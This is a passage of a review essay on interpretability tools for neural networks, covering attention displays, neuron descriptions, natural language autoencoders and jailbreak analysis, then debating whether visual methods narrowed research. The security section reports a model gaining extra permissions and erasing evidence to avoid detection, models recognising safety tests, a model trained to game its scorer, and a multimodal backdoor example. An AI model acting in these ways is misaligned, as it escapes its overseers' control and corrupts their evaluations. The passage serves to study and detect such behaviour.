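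*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) found that the derivatives are a poor guide to which replacements will raise the activation. Among the 1,024 highest-ranked replacements, those near the top were hardly more likely to raise it than those near the bottom, although a few near the top raised it much more. The paper's method starts with words to which the language model assigns high probability and develops several separate groups of prompts. On 486 sparse autoencoder features from Google's Gemma 2 2B, it reached a higher activation than the older method 70% of the time.

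They also tested whether penalising gibberish helps. Adding the penalty to the older method made the search less successful, and three raters found the resulting prompts no easier to interpret. The raters saw the prompts next to a description of each feature and the passages that activated it most strongly, so their ratings measure how well a prompt fits a known meaning, not whether anyone could have worked out the meaning from the prompt.

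Thompson and colleagues call the technique "dreaming" because they think "feature visualization" is the wrong term when nothing is visual. A person has to read the resulting text, and may have to read several versions to see what they have in common. Each feature also needs its own search, whereas one pass through a large collection of text can supply examples for thousands of features. The standard approach is therefore still to look for examples in existing text.

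### Coloured text and attention diagrams

The simplest display prints a passage and colours each token according to a neuron's activation. Since the tokens keep their order, this works much like a heatmap over a photograph. A viewer can see at a glance where the neuron is active, but has to read the words to guess why.

Attention gives researchers more to visualise. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which separately calculate how much each token should draw on earlier ones. A head computes a query vector and a key vector for every token. The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more it draws on that earlier token.

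*BertViz*, an interactive tool, displays the attention between tokens for individual heads and for all the heads in a model. *AttentionViz* (Yeh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) plots queries and keys together as dots, so that users can see patterns across many passages. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built a tool that traces a prediction back through the model to particular heads and neurons.

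Anthropic's *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of what such displays can reveal. It uses an interactive tool to examine heads in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5. A user picks a head with an extreme value on some measure, browses passages where it is active, and points at a token to see which earlier tokens it draws on.

In one passage of verse, a head connected "gleam" with the line break after "dream". Many heads help a model to repeat text by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying whatever followed it. But "gleam" had not occurred before. To find out what the head was matching, the researchers broke down its score for this pair of tokens:

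score = Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (Qfᵢ · Kgⱼ)

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the two tokens, fᵢ and gⱼ are the directions of those features, and Q and K are the head's weights for queries and keys. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features to the score. For example, two features with activations of 2 and 3 add 3 to the score if their directions have a dot product of 0.5 after multiplication by the weights. The head was matching rhymes, and the largest contribution came from a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line paired with one for a line break after an "ee" sound.

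The researchers found three behaviours in another head just by looking at coloured passages. The head connected the two tokens of a year such as 1776, the parts of long words, and a line break with the previous one. The display didn't show that the head stops connecting the tokens of years at 1986. The researchers discovered this by trying different years in the same sentence.

A third head was harder to understand because it connected the names of places and people in no obvious way. Luger and colleagues typed in their own sentences and noticed that the head seemed to pick out items that didn't belong. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and wrongly stated that all five were in the same country. In 98% of the sentences, the head connected the country's name more strongly to the foreign city than to any of the other four.

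This still didn't explain why the head connected "Ivory", from "Ivory Coast", with the word "a" in a passage about a trip to Zambia. An earlier head had added information about Zambia to the activations at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the strength of the connection fell from 0.87 to 0.08. A display of the words alone could not have shown this, because the activations contained the information about Zambia, not the word itself.

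These displays are widely available. In June 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) announced pages for more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models.

### When the strongest passages mislead

A neuron in an image model can be presented as the nine photographs that activate it most strongly. The counterpart for a neuron in a language model is a list of its top passages, which people interpret almost entirely by reading.

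*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron can suggest different labels for it in different collections of text. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences in a collection of questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. In sentences from Wikipedia, the same neuron seemed to respond to historical events or to sentences that begin with a date. In novels, its top sentences described people taking out or handling objects. Someone who had used only one of these collections would probably have been confident in the wrong label.

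Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences were chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets that most strongly activated a single neuron, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets. But they also found one in 82% of the sets that most strongly activated a random combination of neurons. A clear pattern is therefore weak evidence that a neuron represents anything in particular.

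A BERT neuron can seem to represent different concepts in different text collections, partly because BERT gives sentences on similar subjects similar activation vectors. Suppose that the Quora collection has questions about songs near (5, 9) and questions about colours near (2, 8), while Wikipedia has sentences with dates near (5, −9) and sentences about geography near (2, −8). If the first coordinate is a neuron's activation, its top sentences are about songs in Quora and contain dates in Wikipedia. Each list looks coherent because it comes from a single cluster, although the activation only measures a sentence's position along the first axis.

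Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several collections of text. Studying a model on one narrow task can mislead in the same way as using a single collection. Earlier research had described an attention head in Claude Haiku 3.5 as selecting answers to multiple-choice questions. When Luger and colleagues looked at ordinary text, none of the head's strongest examples contained such a question. They now think it has the more general role of finding relevant content that the model is about to repeat. They aren't sure, partly because they have no description precise enough to test against every example.

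### Descriptions written and scored by a model

GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, far too many for people to read about one by one. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had another model, OpenAI's GPT-4, write the descriptions. They also found a way to score the descriptions without a person. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* outlines the three steps:

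1. GPT-4 receives passages with the neuron's activation for each token and writes a short description of what activates it.
2. GPT-4 then receives the description and predicts the activations for some text.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

For example, a neuron might have activations of 0, 2, 0 and 8 for the words "The film was great". From the description "words of praise", GPT-4 might predict 0, 0, 0 and 10. The correlation between the predicted and actual activations is 0.97, so the description is good. From the description "words about cinema", it might predict 0, 10, 0 and 0, which gives a correlation of −0.09.

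OpenAI published descriptions and scores for every neuron. Over 1,000 descriptions, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. Scores improved when OpenAI asked GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its descriptions. The method seems to have improved since, judging by the results of Tigges and colleagues mentioned earlier.

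Researchers therefore no longer have to look at a neuron's activations to get a description or to find out which descriptions are poor. But a description can predict activations well and still leave out what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active at full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or help to count sentences.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested the descriptions more strictly. The first test was whether a neuron is active whenever the text refers to the concept in its description, and inactive otherwise. The second was whether changing the neuron's activation affects how the model handles that concept. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates on the first test, and the neurons had little or no effect in the second.

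### Dashboards and attribution graphs

Sparse autoencoders changed what researchers describe more than how they display it. Researchers usually display a feature on a dashboard, a web page that combines several of the older methods. A typical dashboard has a short label, often written by a model, above a list of the passages that activate the feature most strongly, with the active tokens in colour. A bar chart shows how often different activation values occur, and two lists show the words that the feature makes more likely and less likely to come next. The colours and the chart help readers find the important parts quickly, but readers have to read the text to work out what the feature means.

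Even so, nobody can read all the dashboards. The set of sparse autoencoders that Cardoso and colleagues used has about 16,000 features for each of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers. At one minute per feature, reading them all would take nearly 7,000 hours. Researchers therefore search the labels or let software rank the features for a particular prompt, and they may miss any feature with a bad label.

Dashboards remain in use. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts them, announced a new collection of features for Google's Gemma models on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, in January 2026. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool and includes early work on a new kind.

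While a dashboard describes one feature at a time, an attribution graph shows how features act together to produce one particular answer. Each node is an active feature, and each line is an estimate of how much one feature influenced another or the answer. The estimate uses derivatives, much as AEVis does for neurons in an image classifier. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* used such graphs to study Claude Haiku 3.5. According to *J-Space* (2026), the processes that study traced included multi-step reasoning and planning rhymes.

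For example, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the model used the tool. The tool's result also influenced the output, but less than this earlier answer did.

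A viewer learns more from the picture itself here than on a dashboard, because the viewer can follow the lines from the problem to the answer. But without labels, the graph would show only that some unknown things influenced others. As with Summit's graphs, only an experiment can confirm the influences it shows.

### Translating activations into words

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the outputs of sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs are themselves complex. One response is to train a language model to put activations into words.

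Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about another model's activations. They insert an activation vector v at a placeholder in the question:

new h = h + |h| · v/|v|

Here h is the answering model's own activation vector at the placeholder, and |h| is its length. The formula rescales v to the same length before adding it, so activations of any size can be used. The question might be whether the original text was positive. Training used about a million questions with known answers, including some about the instructions another model had received and others about the words just before or after the activations.

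Researchers tested an activation oracle on models that others had trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models with secret instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret tested, however, a method that only prompted the model did better than the oracle.

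An activation oracle's answers have two weaknesses as evidence. A question such as "Does the model think the user is Russian?" suggests an answer, and the oracle might repeat it regardless of what the activations contain. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording the questions could change the scores by 10%. Answers can also be too vague. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

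Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed an alternative that needs no questions, the natural language autoencoder. One model turns an activation vector into a few paragraphs of text, and another tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training rewards both for reducing the difference between the original vector and the recovered one. The measure of success is

1 − (squared error) / (squared error from always guessing the average vector)

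so 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means that the text was no help. Their systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This reward does not require the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score kept rising. To prevent this, the researchers first trained both models on ordinary summaries of text and added a penalty that helped keep the descriptions readable.

The descriptions have led to at least one discovery that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English prompt. Russian kept coming up in the descriptions long before the reply began, as if the model had taken the user for a Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their replies were left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched.

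Researchers also changed the behaviour of Opus 4.6 by editing a description of its activations. When the model had to complete a rhyme that would normally end in "rabbit", they replaced the description's references to rabbits with references to mice. They then turned both versions of the description back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

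However, many individual statements in the descriptions are false. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for general themes and trusting claims more if they recur at several tokens. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so it's unclear how well this advice works for claims about what the model is thinking.

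*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the problem lies in the reward. A text can contain enough information to pick out an activation without describing it correctly, much as a shelf mark identifies a library book without describing its contents. The wrong Korean source might help the second model recover the vector because it points to the right period of history. This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that deleting false but related claims from the descriptions harmed recovery more than deleting unrelated ones.

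*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites similar evidence from Chalnev, who developed the same idea independently. Chalnev's descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations with weights trained to detect some property, classified the same activations better.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports the most direct test, which used the open model Qwen3-8B and questions with known answers. When asked about a writer's age group or native language, or the period when a book was written, the model nearly always answered more accurately from descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had but could not readily report.

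All the scores rose during the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period and the techniques behind mathematical answers, even though recovery of the vectors kept improving. This strongly supports Šekrst and Geld's argument, because it shows that the reward can rise while the text becomes less useful.

Bazzani and Mossing also rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions considerably more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague.

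### Tools for finding security problems

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its safety training should prevent, such as instructions for a crime. Visual analytics researchers have built several tools for studying jailbreaks. *JailbreakLens* (2024) helps users see which prompts succeed, compare their components and keywords, and edit a prompt to test an idea. It analyses prompts and responses rather than activations. It was evaluated through a case study, technical tests and expert interviews.

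Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *NeuroBreak*, a system for examining a language model's internals, over four months with three specialists in security, trustworthy machine learning and interpretability. It uses five types of jailbreak, with 100 examples of each for analysis and another 100 for testing.

The system first trains a linear probe in each layer to distinguish harmful content from harmless content. Activations from different layers aren't directly comparable, but the probes' outputs are, so a flow diagram can show where successful and failed attacks begin to diverge. Next, the system identifies neurons that matter for safety and classifies each one by whether it generally pushes towards harmful content and by what it contributes in the case at hand. A circular diagram shows these roles and the links between neurons. The user can switch neurons off to see whether the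 model's behaviour changes.

Visual inspection matters more here than in most current work on language models, because the user has to compare flows and notice when a neuron's role changes. Zhang and colleagues evaluated the system with case studies, expert comments, and an experiment that retrained selected neurons. The experiment is the most informative evidence, because it could have shown that the neurons experts picked were unimportant. It would be more informative still if it compared those neurons with ones that software picked without anyone looking at the diagrams.

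Laboratories also look for security problems by reading descriptions of activations. Bazzani and Mossing report that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a way to gain extra permissions on a computer and then removed the evidence. Natural language autoencoders described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

These descriptions can also help show whether a safety test is realistic, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked 50 tokens per response for descriptions that mentioned a test. They flagged 4% of transcripts from ordinary coding sessions, but more than 5% in 10 of 16 tests. In seven of those ten, the model's output never mentioned being tested. The rate fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. They warn that the figures are useful for comparing tests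 but don't show how strongly the model suspects it is being tested.

Some of the reading is now automated too. In another experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained to exploit supposed biases in the system that scored its answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned from fictitious research that this would score well. Another language model had to find out why it behaved this way.

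Investigators with a natural language autoencoder could identify the cause without access to the training data, but sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but not the general idea of exploiting the scoring system. The result also depended on the layer used to train the natural language autoencoder, as descriptions from a later layer included particular biases but not their cause. When investigators could search only the part of the training data that contained the fictitious research, they often found that research almost immediately, and the descriptions gave them no further advantage.

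## Has the emphasis on visual tools narrowed the research agenda?

Activation maximisation, Grad-CAM and Network Dissection all began with images, and researchers later adapted them to other data. One could argue that this order did lasting harm. Pictures of image networks were easy to make and publish, so researchers developed their methods on images, then built benchmarks, free software and standards of proof to match. Anyone who wanted to explain a network that monitors pumps had no labelled examples to test a method on, no software to download and no striking picture to publish. Few people tried, so methods for such data stayed poor, which discouraged further attempts.

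This is a claim about causes. Even if most research does concern images, there may be other reasons for that.

### Who makes the criticism

Kary Främling, who leads an explainable AI (XAI) team at Umeå University in Sweden, comes closest to arguing that the emphasis on visual tools has narrowed research. In the abstract of a talk, Främling writes that "a majority of XAI research" seems to concentrate on explaining image classification. Such explanations are "visually attractive" and may help developers check what a network has learned, but Främling sees no added value in them for someone whose loan application an AI system has refused. Främling gives no figures in the abstract, and objects as much to the limited usefulness of these explanations as to the neglect of other research.

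Researchers working with time series have made similar remarks. *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes* (2019) observes that explanation methods had mostly dealt with images and tables whose classes are easy to separate. *TSXplain* (2019) explains decisions about time series in words and statistics, but most of the earlier work it discusses is about images. According to *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022), most methods for time series are adapted from methods for images or language. These adaptations may therefore miss patterns that recur over time or relationships between sensors. For example, falling blood pressure may matter only if the patient's heart rate is rising, and a heatmap that colours each curve separately wouldn't show this.

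LIME is an example of how an adaptation can go wrong. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how LIME explains an answer about a photograph by hiding patches under a neutral colour, such as black, and an answer about a text by removing words. But blood pressure has no obvious neutral value. A reading of zero would mean that the patient's heart had stopped, and the network might react to that rather than to the missing information.

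These sources say that other data have been studied less or with unsuitable methods, but they don't argue that pictures were the cause. Leavitt and Morcos don't argue this either. They criticise researchers for trusting pictures too readily, not for neglecting data that can't be seen.

### What the counts show

Surveys of the field mostly agree on which types of data researchers studied first, and these included more than images. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) reported no known work on interpreting models for data other than images, text and tables. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) still treated these as the three principal types of data. However, it concentrated on methods with usable software, which tends to exclude types of data for which nobody has released any. In their preface to the conference proceedings *Explainable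 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Guidotti, Schmid and Longo recall a strong early focus on images and tables. Guidotti also led the 2018 survey, so these accounts are not entirely independent.

Nauta and colleagues likewise found that images, text and tables were the most common inputs in the 312 papers they examined. The papers came from 12 conferences, including two on computer vision and one on language but none on speech or signal processing. Their input categories included video, graphs and time series but not sound, which had to go under "other".

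The prominence of tables counts against the criticism. Researchers have worked from the start on explaining data such as spreadsheets of bank customers, which don't make attractive pictures. Some also tried early on to avoid depending on one type of input. In *Modeling Latent Attention Within Neural Networks*, Grimm, Arumugam and colleagues (2017) presented a way to highlight the important parts of an input "irrespective of the data modality", although they tested it only on images and language.

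In reviews that give exact numbers, the balance depends heavily on what they count. La Rosa and colleagues counted 40 interactive tools for feature attribution, which shows how much each part of the input influenced the answer. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) examined 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from AI systems. Johnson and colleagues list the inputs used in 29 studies of networks that recognise emotions and related states, such as pain. A dash means that the review excluded a type of data or didn't count it separately.

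| Type of data | Attribution tools | Healthcare user studies | Emotion recognition studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images or video | 12 | 27 images, 8 video | 20 |
| Text | 15 | 4 | – |
| Tables | – | 35 | – |
| Time series | 9 | 12 | – |
| Graphs | – | 7 | – |
| Sound alone | – | 1 | 1 |
| Several types | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Text is more common than images among the attribution tools, and tables are more common than images in the healthcare studies, even though hospitals produce many scans. (The healthcare figures add up to more than 82, so some studies must appear under more than one type, although the review lists only two as mixing types.) These two columns don't support the idea that images have crowded out everything else. But the healthcare review covers only studies that tested explanations on people with relevant knowledge or experience, so it doesn't show how many methods researchers developed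 for each type of data.

The literature on images is large. *A Systematic Review of Explainable CNNs for Image Classification* categorises 130 recent papers from leading conferences and journals, all about one type of network doing one type of task. But without a comparable figure for other kinds of data, it is hard to tell whether research favours images.

### The imbalance is clearest for neurons

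La Rosa and colleagues also report that most of the 67 systems they reviewed belong to computer vision, which seems to conflict with their figures for attribution tools. Much of the difference probably comes from tools that show what neurons have learned. They found 22 of these. They cite 12 that represent neurons with pieces of photographs or computed images, but only three that use word clouds for networks that process text. (Elsewhere they say that a third of the 22 support images, which doesn't match their own list.)

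The criticism therefore fits research on network internals better than explainable AI as a whole. This makes sense because a bar chart can show how much a customer's income affected a decision, but a picture of what a neuron detects works only if people can recognise the input.

Tools for examining neurons also seem not to have spread far beyond the people who build networks. Of the 67 systems, 19 were for a particular field, such as games, linguistics or medicine. Sixteen of these used feature attribution and none explained learned features. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that explanations of learned features are mainly for deep learning researchers and less effective for experts in other fields, though they caution that 19 systems is a small sample. These experts may also have little use for such explanations. A doctor wants to know why the network flagged a particular patient, and a catalogue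 of neurons wouldn't explain that, however clear its pictures were.

The intended users of the attribution tools also differed by type of data. Only one image tool was for end users, who know little or nothing about deep learning. Five of the nine time-series tools were for end users, four of them in healthcare. This supports Främling's point that explanations of image networks mostly help developers. It also suggests that researchers did build tools for less readable data when someone needed them. Such tools take longer to build because designers have to work with specialists, and La Rosa and colleagues think this has limited how many exist.

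### Other explanations for the imbalance

People try to explain neural networks where neural networks are in use. Nauta and colleagues found that 75% of the papers they examined explained neural networks, and suggest this may be because the networks perform well and are opaque. Convolutional networks took over image recognition soon after 2012. For tabular data, methods based on decision trees remained strong competitors for much longer, so there were fewer networks to explain. Pictures of neurons in loan-approval networks would probably be rare even if researchers had never made them for image-recognition networks.

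Image data are also easier to get than many other kinds. Any researcher could download ImageNet, but hospitals, banks and companies rarely release patient records, loan files or network traffic. According to *Explaining Deep Classification of Time-Series Data with Learned Prototypes*, deep learning on heart recordings was still small in scale in 2019, typically using single beats or stretches of about ten seconds.

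Most of the people writing about explanations are computer scientists, who tend to work with public data they already know. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) collected about 5,200 papers and counted them by field of study. Computer science was so dominant that the paper left it out of a second chart to make the other fields readable.

However, the data available depends partly on what researchers choose to work on. Somebody had to decide that the labelled images for Network Dissection were worth the effort, and a similar effort could have produced labelled vibrations. The availability of data therefore isn't a fully separate explanation, though this doesn't prove that pictures influenced the choice.

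Commercial demand may be the most important factor. Guidotti, Schmid and Longo say that demand for explanations grows as AI spreads to new areas, and they mention the European AI Act's transparency requirements. Language is the clearest example. Once language models became the main product of the leading AI companies, much of the research on network internals moved to text within a few years, even though activation maximisation works badly on text and nobody had a catalogue of neurons to start from. This move should have been much harder if habits and software from image research had trapped the field. The same companies do a large share of the research on network internals, and vibration recordings and network traffic have never been as important to them.

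A simpler explanation is that researchers prefer data that people can understand. The 2018 survey describes tables as the format people understand most easily, then says that images and text are perhaps even easier. The surveys found these three types to be the most studied. This explanation accounts for tables, which the explanation based on pictures can't easily do.

But ease of understanding doesn't explain why sound has received so little attention, since people recognise a bark or an angry voice immediately. Unlike photographs and text, sound can't be printed in an article. I would therefore expect a preference for pictures to affect research on sound the most, and the table above shows only one study of sound alone in each of two reviews.

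In healthcare this may only mean that few medical AI systems use sound. Emotion recognition is a better test, because a voice can reveal as much about someone's mood as a face. Yet 20 of the 29 studies used only images or video. Part of the difference may come from Johnson and colleagues' search terms, which included "facial expression" but no equivalent phrase for voices. Another eight studies combined sound with text or video, so researchers hadn't ignored it. Still, a preference for things that can be shown on a page probably explains some of the gap.

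### Models that take several kinds of input

Another possible gap is that most explanations deal with one kind of input at a time. Sorting research into images, text and sound hides this gap. La Rosa and colleagues found only two systems that addressed attribution for models with mixed inputs. Both show how much each kind of input contributed, for a single answer and across a whole data set.

Even that can miss what matters. Suppose that a network listens to a remark and estimates the probability that it is sarcastic. For a neutral sentence in a normal voice, it says 10%. Praise in a normal voice also gets 10%, and a neutral sentence in a flat voice gets 15%. Praise in a flat voice gets 80%. The effect of the combination, beyond the separate effects of the words and the voice, is

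f(both) − f(words) − f(voice) + f(neither) = 80 − 10 − 15 + 10 = 65 percentage points

As in the earlier loan example, Shapley values would hide this by giving 32.5 points to the words and 37.5 to the voice. Side-by-side heatmaps of the words and the sound would also hide it.

Some researchers have tried to show such combinations. Johnson and colleagues describe a sarcasm detector that calculates and displays how strongly the words, voice and face conflict. Its developers checked the explanations by looking at a few examples. Johnson and colleagues also describe M²Lens, an interactive tool that shows how different kinds of input affect a prediction. Its developers evaluated it through case studies with three experts.

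The gap matters for security too. An attacker could plant a backdoor triggered only by a certain phrase in the text together with a certain patch in the image. A program that searched for a suspicious patch while keeping the text ordinary would miss it, as would one that searched only the text.

It is hard to say whether this is now the larger gap. Each review in the table that counts sound separately found more studies with mixed inputs than with sound alone. But the emotion review searched for papers in November 2022 and the healthcare review in May 2024. Many more models now accept text, images and sound together, and if methods for explaining combined inputs haven't kept up, the gap will have grown since then.

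### Separating cause from correlation

Counts of papers about explanations can't show whether images get more than their share, because they leave out how many networks there are to explain. A fairer measure for each type of data would be

(share of explanation papers) / (share of all neural network papers)

Suppose that images account for 60% of explanation papers and 40% of all neural network papers, while sound accounts for 2% and 5%. Dividing the first share by the second gives 1.5 for images and 0.4 for sound, so image networks would get nearly four times as much explanation research relative to how often they are studied. If both ratios were close to 1, explanation research would match the mix of networks being studied, and there would be no narrowing to explain. The reviews discussed here don't make this comparison.

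A high ratio for images could still be due to demand, so it would also matter when the ratio rose. Olah and colleagues released Lucid, their free library for visualising image networks, in 2018. If tools like this drew researchers towards images, the ratio should have risen faster after their release. If it had already been rising at the same rate for years, the tools were more likely a response to existing interest.

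Audio classification could help test whether researchers favour networks that take pictures as input, because the data and the demand for explanations can be kept the same. Some networks classify recordings from spectrograms and others from raw waveforms, as in the experiments by Becker and colleagues. Researchers could compare how often people publish explanations for each kind, among networks that do the same task about equally well. If spectrogram networks get far more attention, the likely reason is that their inputs are pictures, which also lets researchers reuse software written for photographs.

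An experiment could test whether pictures are easier to publish. Each reviewer would receive one of two versions of an article about a pump-monitoring network. Both would report the same findings and evidence, but one would present the results as heatmaps and the other as a table of numbers. Higher scores for the heatmap version would show that reviewers favour pictures. A follow-up survey could ask researchers whether this preference had affected which data they chose to study.
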